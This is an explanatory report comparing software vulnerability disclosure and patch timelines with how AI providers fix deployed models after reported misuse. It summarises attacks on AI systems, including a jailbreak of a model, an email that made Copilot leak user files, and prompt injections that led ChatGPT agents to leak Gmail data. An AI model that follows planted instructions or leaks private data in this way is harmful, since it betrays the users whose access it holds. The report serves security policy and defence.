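# How AI developers fix deployed models after reported misuse, compared with software vulnerability management

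## How software flaws are fixed and what can be changed in a deployed AI system

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents keep changing them after release, often in response to misuse. When someone reports that a system will help with something harmful, the provider changes it so that it no longer helps, or helps less often. The provider may edit the model's instructions, retrain a filter, send some requests to another model, replace the model or rewrite its rules of use. A change made to alter what a deployed system will do is called a behavioural patch. Providers do not announce every patch, and one that they keep from users and outside evaluators is called a silent update.

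Software companies have repaired reported flaws for decades, using shared public identifiers, severity scores and deadlines. These practices developed mainly around programs that customers install on their own machines. An AI model that runs only on its provider's servers differs from such programs in ways that affect what outsiders can time and check.

### One software flaw from report to repair

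On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a code library that many websites use to build their pages. The flaw let an attacker without an account run code on the servers of affected sites. Davidson sent the report through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws, and Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw the next day. Developers had a fix on 1 December, spent two days checking it with hosting companies and other affected projects, and published it with a public notice on 3 December. The dates are from *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025).

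In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to those who can repair it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, so that attackers do not learn of it while every user is exposed. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes an ideal process in which the vendor checks the report, quickly acknowledges it and tells the reporter when to expect a patch, which the reporter may test before its release. Checking a report takes work. The security team for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026).

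The React flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public system that gives each known software flaw an identifier so that vendors, customers and researchers can refer to it unambiguously. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of them vendors, may assign identifiers within a stated scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the vendor usually gets the first opportunity to assign one. If the vendor declines to do so for a publicly known flaw, or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme decides whether the flaw exists and, if so, directs another organisation to assign the identifier. Where the vendor is not a CNA, MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, can assign one as a last resort. Because the identifier refers to the flaw itself, it can be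 assigned before a fix exists.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a severity scale that runs up to 10, and React's flaw scored 10.0. A customer with many patches waiting can use the score to decide which to install first.

In the public notice, React listed the vulnerable and repaired versions, told users to upgrade immediately and withheld further technical details until the fix had spread. Each site then had to install the new version. Speed mattered because a working public exploit was circulating about 30 hours after the notice (Davidson, 2025, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*). Some hosting companies had added temporary mitigations, but React warned customers not to depend on them. Willis (2025), of Google's security team Project Zero, wrote that for the end user, a flaw is fixed only when the update is on the device.

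Few repairs go this smoothly. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a memory flaw that a developer first noticed signs of in 2024. The security team drafted several competing fixes. Some would have broken existing programs or opened new ways to crash a server, and others required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw. A researcher reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, and the fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after that report and about two years after the first signs.

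Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, days before the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, operators still had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patched package and how to check that they had received it.

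### Where the 90-day deadline came from

A vendor has little reason to hurry when a flaw is reported privately. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable. Project Zero (2019) reported that under this arrangement many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero therefore decided to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a fix existed.

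Google (2015) extended the 90-day rule to the rest of the company and called it a "middle-of-the-road" choice. CERT, the US coordination centre for flaw reports, allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, another disclosure programme, allowed 120. The Zero Day Initiative had recently cut its deadline from 180 days, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, while Microsoft objected that faster is not always better. The 90-day deadline therefore began as a judgement about how quickly the industry could manage to fix flaws. Google supported it with its own record, which showed that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 repaired flaws in time, and added a 14-day grace period for patches that were nearly ready.

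By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline, including the grace period, for 95.5% of Project Zero's reports. That figure probably overstates the industry's general performance, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

The case for 90 days also assumed that a flaw would stay private for months. AI tools that find flaws have weakened that assumption, because someone else may soon find the same flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero's limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Silvanovich applies one deadline to all flaws, arguing that a severity score measures harm to users and is unrelated to whether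 attackers will find the flaw. Anthropic's deadlines cover flaws it reports to other software makers and set no limit for repairs to its own models' behaviour.

### What a provider can change in an AI system

A request to a hosted AI system passes through several components, and the provider can change each one separately. The times below are rough estimates based on the work involved, and a cautious provider may take much longer.

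The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a provider gives a model before the user's own text. Editing it and sending the new text to the servers can take minutes, and most of any delay comes from choosing and testing the wording. Everyone who uses the provider's product gets the new instructions, but developers who build on the same model usually write their own and may see no difference. Side effects are hard to foresee, and a sentence about one subject can change answers on another. The same sentence may also work in some conversations and have no effect in others.

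A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. A provider can make it stricter within hours by lowering the score at which it blocks. Training it to recognise a new kind of request takes days or weeks, because it requires fresh examples and tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one case. The US government restricted the model Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after learning of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier against the jailbreak.

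The new classifier flags ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. It sets its classifiers to block a margin of probably innocent requests, so that a user who gets slightly past the safeguard is still far from the seriously harmful material.

Routing determines which model answers a request. In a fallback, the provider sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable 5's blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. If the second model is already running, the provider can add a routing rule by changing settings, and the rule can take effect within hours. It affects only users whose requests match it. They may get weaker answers, and without a notice they cannot easily tell whether their usual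 model has become worse or a different one has replied.

The most fundamental change is to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider trains the model further, for instance on examples of declining a request, then checks that it has not lost other abilities and replaces the copy on every server. This usually takes weeks or longer. Restoring an earlier version is much quicker, perhaps a day, because the provider has already tested it. New weights affect every user of that version, including developers, and can change the model's tone, accuracy or coding skill as well as the behaviour the provider meant to fix, so some providers offer developers dated versions that are meant not to change.

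A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A provider can publish a new one quickly, and it applies to all customers, but it doesn't change the model's answers unless the provider also changes another layer. The policy gives the provider grounds to act against accounts. To enforce it, the provider searches past use for patterns of misuse and suspends the customers responsible. A suspension takes effect at once, although finding the pattern may take far longer. It stops only that customer, so the same prompt still works for others, and a mistaken suspension shuts out someone who did nothing wrong.

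After a single report, a provider may change several layers in turn. It might add a line to the system prompt the same day, a classifier two weeks later and new weights in the next release. The date of the fix then depends on which change one counts. The early changes resemble the hosting companies' temporary mitigations for React, which reduced the danger but did not remove the flaw.

### Five clocks

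Claims about how fast a company repaired something often mix up different intervals. Five of them need separate measurement.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | React flaw, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to acknowledgement | The report reaches the provider | The provider confirms it | 1 day |
| Report to fix (time to fix) | The report reaches the provider | A working fix is in service or ready to install | 4 days |
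| Fix to installation | The fix is ready | A given customer runs it | Different for each customer |
| Fix to outside verification | The fix is ready | Someone independent has tested it | Testing possible from the day of release |
| Fix to public notice | The fix is ready | The provider tells the public | Same day |

For a hosted model, the delay between releasing a fix and users installing it nearly disappears. Once the provider changes the classifier on its own servers, every customer has the change without downloading anything. Some delay can remain if the provider updates its servers in stages or sells the model through other companies' clouds. Models whose weights anyone can download still have the full delay, because the developer cannot update the copies on other people's machines.

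A supplier's repair speed is the time from report to fix, excluding the time a customer takes to install it. Suppose a software vendor fixes a flaw in 4 days and a customer installs the fix 20 days later, while an AI provider repairs its hosted model in 10 days. The software vendor was faster, at 4 days against 10. Comparing the customer's 20-day installation delay with the provider's 10-day repair would wrongly suggest that the AI provider was twice as fast. Hosting still benefits the customer, who is exposed for 10 days after the report instead of 24 because there is no fix to install.

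Developers also have less incentive to announce a fix when they host the software themselves. React's maintainers had to tell the public, because the fix protected nobody until customers installed it. The provider of a hosted model can complete a repair silently. Public notice can also come before a fix exists, as when Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw at its deadline.

Outside verification is affected most, because the old version of a hosted model usually becomes unavailable when the provider replaces it. With React, anyone could download the old and new versions and compare them. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of hosted systems cannot readily see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair. Verification can be difficult for conventional software too. Silvanovich wrote that Project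 Zero often exchanges several messages with a vendor before they agree on whether a flaw is fixed, and that code that never ships to users is especially hard to judge. Outsiders can still check a hosted repair if the provider gives them access to both versions. Anthropic did so for Fable 5, when researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards.

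### Removing a fault and lowering a failure rate

React's flaw was in the code that decodes data arriving at the server. A developer could find and correct that code, then resend the hostile request to check whether the attack still worked. PHP's memory flaw occurred only when a request reached its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, so a single failed attack would prove little. A programmer could still trace how the error arose and change the code to prevent it.

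Software fixes sometimes fail. BeyondMachines reported that the first repair of a related React flaw was incomplete and left some versions exposed. Developers could again locate the remaining fault and test for it.

Developers can seldom trace a jailbreak to one faulty line of code. The model generates its answers probabilistically, using billions of weights, and Cattell and colleagues point out that such models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. A behavioural patch therefore only makes a bad answer less likely. For example, Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases.

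The protection implied by such a figure depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because a given wording may fail every time and a provider can suspend an account after noticing a run of blocked requests. A successful attempt may also give the attacker little, as Anthropic says of the few answers that still get past its classifier.

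Testing the repair also requires statistics. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% needs about 300 attempts with no failures. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test, and a reworded version of the technique may have a different failure rate. The evaluator must also count false positives, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass the first test.

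The CVE system fits this kind of weakness poorly. Under the CVE Program's rules, being able to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. A safety classifier appears to be such a technique, so a jailbreak that bypasses one would often receive no identifier. However, a CVE Numbering Authority is not allowed to reject a case solely because the product is an AI system, and it should assign an identifier if it still cannot decide after a good-faith effort.

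## Software patch deadlines, actual patch times and fixes inside hosted services

When a vendor publishes a fix, each customer still has to install it. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which set new deadlines for federal civilian agencies to install fixes. The directive does not bind the companies that write the software. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, contractors and cloud providers may still face the same requirements through their government contracts.

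### Deadlines for installing a patch

BOD 26-04 replaces two older directives. BOD 19-02 (2019) gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. BOD 22-01 (2021) created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the government's list of software flaws that attackers have already used, and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly found flaw on the list. CISA (2026) wants agencies to fix high-risk flaws faster and put off low-risk ones, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

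Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, but each agency must determine which of its own machines are exposed. The questions do not include the CVSS severity score. The table below rearranges the sixteen possible combinations of answers from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

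| Publicly reachable | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus check for intruders | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus check for intruders | 60 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
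| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

A patch fixes a vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already exploited it, so CISA sometimes requires agencies to look for intruders as well. Its guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, is to collect evidence before patching, because some of it is held in memory and is lost when a machine restarts. The agency should have a written report within 72 hours.

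A flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a device that sits between the internet and an organisation's internal applications, shows how the answers can change (dates from ComplianceHub, 2026). Citrix released a patch on 30 June and described the flaw as a memory error that could make the device unstable. That description suggests partial control of an exposed machine, so an agency would have had 60 days, or 14 if attackers could automate the attack. On 14 August the security company watchTowr showed that an attacker without an account could run code on the device. The flaw now met every criterion except a KEV listing, and the table gives three days for that combination. Attacks followed, and on 26 August CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog with a deadline of 29 August and also required agencies to check for intruders.

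Disconnecting a NetScaler device from the internet at that point would not have extended the deadline, because a listed flaw that allows automated attacks and total control must be fixed within three days whether or not the device is connected. On the same day, CISA added a 2015 flaw in a Red Hat Linux component and set a deadline of 9 September. Only an attacker who already has access to the machine can use that flaw.

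Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply fully. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that CISA does not explain what to do when no patch exists. Agencies may also lack the ratings they need. CISA promises them for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found them for only 45.8%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such ratings.

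### How long customers take

Few organisations were patching this quickly before the directive. Verizon's annual breach report for 2026 found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a KEV flaw, up from 32 a year earlier, and fully patched 26% of KEV flaws, down from 38%. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports these figures, which come from more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon's report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The sample is much broader than the federal agencies that CISA can command, so it cannot show how well those agencies will comply with the directive.

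The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each affected installation separately and reports that 35% were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Qualys's median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days. Verizon's median is 43 days, probably because the two measure different things. The Qualys median probably covers only installations that were repaired, while Verizon's probably measures the time an organisation takes to deal with all its affected installations.

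Abbasi blames the growing number of installations that need fixing. Installations affected by KEV flaws rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years, and organisations fell further behind even though they fixed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year. Qualys has an interest in concluding that human teams cannot keep up, because it sells automated patching. But Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, reached a similar conclusion, telling an audience that "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

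All of this measures how long patches take to install. A hosted AI provider's fix times should instead be compared with the time software vendors take to produce a fix.

### How long vendors take

Google Project Zero now publishes dates for each flaw it reports. Its *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists 51 reports made in 2026 before 25 August. By 3 November, vendors had resolved 45 of them, and the other six were past their deadline. The median time to resolution was 58 days, counting the overdue reports as slower than the rest. The equivalent median for June to December 2025, from *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025), was about 75 days.

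The improvement may largely reflect differences between the vendors in the two lists, since some are far quicker than others. FreeType, a free library for drawing text, dealt with each of its four reports within four days. Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took between 84 and 101 days for each of its four. There is no steady trend over a longer period either. Schoen (2022) reported an average of about 80 days in 2018 and 52 in 2021, although averages and medians are not strictly comparable.

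Even these records give little information about when users were protected. For 35 of the 45 resolved reports, Project Zero does not know when the fix first reached a user's device.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software can receive reports of flaws faster than they patch them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search such software for flaws, and by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). A copy of Anthropic's dashboard from May, posted by Openwall (2026), showed 97 of 1,596 patched, or 6%. The patched share doubled in under six months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch also grew, from 1,499 to 4,458.

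These percentages do not measure repair speed. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without the independent check it uses for the others, so some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers may also have judged some flaws not worth fixing. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

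Anthropic now publishes on its dashboard a hash for each finding, which is a short code calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can read the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. Until then, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word about the finding.

### The strain on the 90-day deadline

The 90-day deadline is under pressure because AI tools make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw during the embargo. Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for this reason, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026).

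A faster repair always helps, but it helps far more when attackers are more likely to find the flaw themselves. If they have a 0.1% chance each day of finding a secret flaw, the chance that they find it within 90 days is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 9%, and within 30 days it is 3%. If the daily chance is 1%, those figures become 60% and 26%. The real daily chance is unknown and must vary widely between flaws.

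Attackers have also become faster after a fix comes out. They can use the patch to locate the flaw, and Verizon warns that AI is cutting the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. In the React case, a working exploit was public in about 30 hours. A customer who takes 43 days to patch is exposed for most of that time, no matter how quickly the vendor acted or how short the embargo was.

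A shorter embargo helps only if the vendor meets it. Otherwise, publication reveals an unpatched flaw to every attacker at once. Of the 51 Project Zero reports from 2026, vendors resolved 26 within 60 days and only 15 within 30. These vendors had a 90-day limit and might have moved faster under a shorter one, since many vendors took more than six months to fix flaws before Project Zero set deadlines. But a shorter limit may not speed up volunteer projects, which often lack the extra engineers that a large company can assign to a repair.

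According to Anthropic, quoted in an article on longform.social, several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. They were also receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Anthropic has a similar bottleneck. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and to including a draft patch where it can. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The deadline for flaws already under attack is 7 days, with a possible 7 more. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. It previously waited 30 days. IT之家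 reports that Anthropic will also negotiate separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.

With these exceptions, the case for 30 days is reasonable for well-staffed vendors but weaker for volunteers. Draft patches save volunteers some writing, but someone who knows the project still has to check whether a patch breaks anything. PHP's developers, for example, found that several of their competing fixes would have broken something.

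### Flaws in hosted services

Customers of a hosted service do not see the provider patch a flaw, and often no public record shows that the flaw existed. Under a policy dated 20 November 2025, OpenAI, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, such as programs that customers install, but not to flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers only flaws that outsiders report, and a flaw must be exploitable and important to qualify for an identifier.

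Jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour are out of scope, and OpenAI directs reports about them to separate channels. A jailbreak of ChatGPT would therefore not get a CVE identifier, both because it concerns model behaviour and because OpenAI would normally fix it on its own servers. Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in July 2026, but this does not oblige it to assign an identifier to every change to a model.

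A flaw without a CVE number cannot appear in the KEV catalog, which lists flaws by that number, and CISA's deadlines depend on the same numbers. A cloud provider may still have to meet other government rules. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had planned to make new rules on handling flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but concluded after BOD 26-04 that this was too slow. Such rules concern flaws in the service's software, though, and a model that gives harmful answers may have no such flaw.

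Microsoft went further than OpenAI by announcing in June 2024 that it would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not have to do anything. It applied this policy to EchoLeak, a flaw in its AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Aim Security found that an attacker could use an email to make Copilot leak information from a user's files and messages, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3. It told customers that they had nothing to install and that it knew of no attacks.

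EchoLeak let an attacker access private data, so it fits the usual definition of a security flaw even though the attack worked through a language model. A jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions usually doesn't expose anyone's data. Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak shows that a provider can assign a CVE number to a flaw it fixes entirely on its own servers, but not whether it should also assign one when it changes what a model refuses to do.

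Microsoft's policy also leaves out flaws rated below critical. Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported in 2025 that Copilot could read a file without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log, the record of who has opened what. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August, rated it important but not critical, and assigned no CVE. Korman published the case after Microsoft said it did not plan to tell customers. In a similar dispute in 2022, Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of quietly fixing a flaw in Azure Synapse, a cloud data service, and playing down the risk.

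### Which reasons for announcing a fix still apply

Software vendors announce patches mainly because customers must install them, which is mostly unnecessary when the provider changes its own servers. Some customers may still have work to do, such as replacing a password or key that the flaw exposed. Behavioural patches can also create work by blocking requests that a customer's product relies on or changing answers that the customer has already tested. Repairs to ordinary server code can have side effects too, but a behavioural patch is meant to change how the system responds. Developers who build on a model therefore have more reason to want notice than customers of most other hosted services.

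Past exposure matters just as much in a hosted service, as Korman's case shows. After Microsoft repaired Copilot, new log entries were reliable again, but a company investigating a suspected leak from the previous spring could still be relying on an incomplete log without knowing it. Later repairs can't restore missing entries, so customers need to know which dates are doubtful, and only Microsoft could tell all of them.

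When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get dangerous instructions, the provider is often the one that needs to investigate. It holds the records and can search them for similar requests, while other users usually have nothing to look for in their own accounts. A business that offers the model to the public through its own website may also need to investigate, because its users may have done the same thing there and it may have the only record of who they were. It has good reason to ask the provider for the dates when the weakness existed and enough detail to search its own logs.

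Providers are harder to hold accountable when they do not announce fixes. Project Zero can calculate that vendors took a median of 58 days because it knows when it reported each flaw and when the vendor resolved it. No comparable public list exists for behavioural patches. A researcher who reports a jailbreak knows the report date but may learn the fix date only if the provider reveals it. A provider could publish both dates without describing the attack. Readers would still have to trust that the fix worked, but they could compare providers and notice reports that had waited for months.

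An announcement can also help other developers, who may have made the same mistake in their own code. Similarly, a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. The provider can warn its competitors privately instead, but this reaches only the companies on its list. It leaves out smaller developers who build on freely downloadable models, and researchers who might have found a better repair.

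### The case for silence

The usual objection to public notice is that it helps attackers. This is true for installed software, because attackers can write an exploit before customers install the patch. Project Zero says it therefore normally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing its full report, and Anthropic's new policy sets the same wait.

Once a provider has fixed a flaw on all its servers, no customer is still running the vulnerable version. If Microsoft has removed the EchoLeak flaw from every server, an attacker who reads about it afterwards cannot use it against Copilot. The objection that disclosure helps attackers is therefore weaker for an ordinary cloud flaw than for installed software, where vendors announce fixes even though some customers are slow to install them.

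The case for not announcing a fix is stronger for behavioural patches, which usually reduce a failure rate without bringing it to zero. If a provider announces that it has strengthened its safeguards against a particular kind of request, attackers also learn where those safeguards were weak. They may look for a rewording that still works, or try the original request on a competitor's model. The provider may also be watching an account that uses the technique and not want to warn its owner.

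These are good reasons to withhold the method or delay an announcement, but they don't justify hiding the fact of a repair forever. Since July 2025, under the policy Willis set out, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week, giving only the vendor, product, date and deadline. This is less than a patch notice would reveal, and it comes earlier. An AI provider could publish similar facts about a behavioural patch once it is in service, and add a hash of the full report so that outsiders could check the details later. For a narrow jailbreak, even the product name and date might help an attacker a little, though probably much less than a description of the requests involved.

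A more practical objection is that AI providers may adjust prompts and classifiers very often, and customers who already struggle to sort urgent patches from trivial ones would gain little from a notice about each adjustment. Verizon found that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11. OpenAI requires a flaw to be exploitable and important before it receives a CVE, which is a sensible way to limit the number of notices. A provider could filter behavioural patches in the same way, announcing those that follow a report of serious misuse or noticeably change what customers receive, and listing the rest in a log for anyone interested.

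## OpenAI's fixes to reported flaws in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5

OpenAI doesn't publish a list of reported flaws and when it fixed them, but outsiders can reconstruct a few cases from 2025 and 2026 that OpenAI or the person who found the flaw has described. The cases with the most complete dates involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by browsing websites, reading a user's email or operating other programs. Someone who takes control of an agent can use whatever access its owner has given it. The dates for jailbreaks of OpenAI's models are much less complete.

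### Four repairs with dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its user, on 17 July 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access and kept testing after the release. It found two flaws that could let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of misdirecting the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

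CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI dates the work only to July and does not describe the fix. One business day can span a weekend, so the fix may have taken up to three calendar days.

A flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that compiles long reports, took far longer to fix. The security company Radware found that an attacker could make the agent leak personal information from a user's Gmail account, and reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 (Radware, 2025). According to Radware's timeline, reproduced in *ShadowLeak* (Paganini, 2025), OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about seven weeks after the report, but did not tell Radware at the time. OpenAI told Radware about the fix on 3 September, about four weeks after making it and 77 days after the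 report (Radware, 2025).

News reports are unclear about these dates. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* can be read as dating the repair to 3 September. The Record reports that OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, which is hard to reconcile with Radware's timeline. Both accounts are consistent with a repair in early August and a formal closing of the report in September.

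In September 2025 a Radware researcher reported further ChatGPT flaws that exposed data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI fixed them in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The fix took between 11 and 15 weeks, depending on the exact day of the report.

The fourth case, AgentForger, affected Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that companies use to build agents connected to their email and files. An attacker who got one employee to click a link could create an agent inside the company with that employee's access and control it. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the flaw within one day and fixed it within four. Zenity sells security products for AI agents.

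According to a timeline from Zenity Labs, Zenity's research group, Zenity reported the ChatGPT agent flaw on 4 June through Bugcrowd, a company that receives flaw reports for OpenAI. OpenAI accepted the report on 5 June and fixed the flaw on 8 June, two working days after Zenity reported it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw That Could Let Attackers Forge an AI* gives the same dates for the report and the fix but says the repair took three days, probably because it counts from the acceptance.

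| Flaw | Kind of fault | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT agent | Software and model behaviour combined | July 2025 | Within one business day | 1 business day or less | OpenAI, 12 September 2025 |
| Deep Research leak | Mainly model behaviour | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | Radware, 18 September 2025 |
| Later leaks from connected services | Mainly model behaviour | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 11 to 15 weeks | Radware, 8 January 2026 |
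| AgentForger | Mainly software | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days | Zenity, 23 July 2026 |

### Software faults and model behaviour

AgentForger was mainly a conventional software flaw. Zenity Labs classes it as a form of cross-site request forgery, a type of web flaw that long predates chatbots. OpenAI removed the setting that let the attack begin, and a tester could confirm the removal with one attempt.

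The fix may have left some work for customers. Zenity Labs traced the attack to two design weaknesses, and removing the setting fixes only one. It also would not delete a hostile agent that an attacker had already created, because such an agent keeps running without any further action by the victim. Companies had reason to search for unfamiliar agents, but Zenity published its account 45 days after the fix.

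The Deep Research flaw, a prompt injection, depended on the model's judgement. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in outside material, such as a web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the material. The developer cannot block all outside material, because the agent needs it to do its job. The developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions, add a filter, or limit what the agent can do with private data. The first two remedies only lower the failure rate. Limiting the agent's access can rule out some kinds of harm, but it makes the agent less useful.

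CAISI's attack needed both kinds of fault, so OpenAI could stop it by repairing either. The speed of the repair suggests a software correction or a new filter, since retraining a model usually takes longer. CAISI could also have easily checked the repair by repeating the attack. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed.

In these cases OpenAI fixed software faults in days and model behaviour in weeks or months. This difference is expected given the work involved, but four cases are too few to show that the type of fault determined the speed. The reporting route may also have mattered, since CAISI worked directly with OpenAI's staff while Radware went through Bugcrowd. Zenity also went through Bugcrowd and got a quick fix, but its report came a year later, when OpenAI may have been better prepared. The seven weeks OpenAI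 took to fix Deep Research are close to the 58-day median for the conventional software vendors on Project Zero's 2026 list.

Radware said it had seen no attackers using the Deep Research flaw. This is weak evidence that none did, because Radware also found that the leak ran entirely on OpenAI's servers and left no trace on a customer's network. Only OpenAI had records that could show whether attackers had used the flaw.

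### The rapid remediation protocol

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's separate process for jailbreaks, the "rapid remediation protocol". A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. The protocol is part of the safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, and it covers weaknesses that emerge after release. OpenAI looks for these weaknesses through social media and other outside sources, a bounty programme for selected researchers, and its users' conversations.

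Every finding goes to one team. The team may check that the jailbreak works and that OpenAI's automated systems missed it. It can then patch those systems, revise the policy, add the case to future tests and decide whether the model needs retraining. It also routinely reviews all the weaknesses found and what it did about them.

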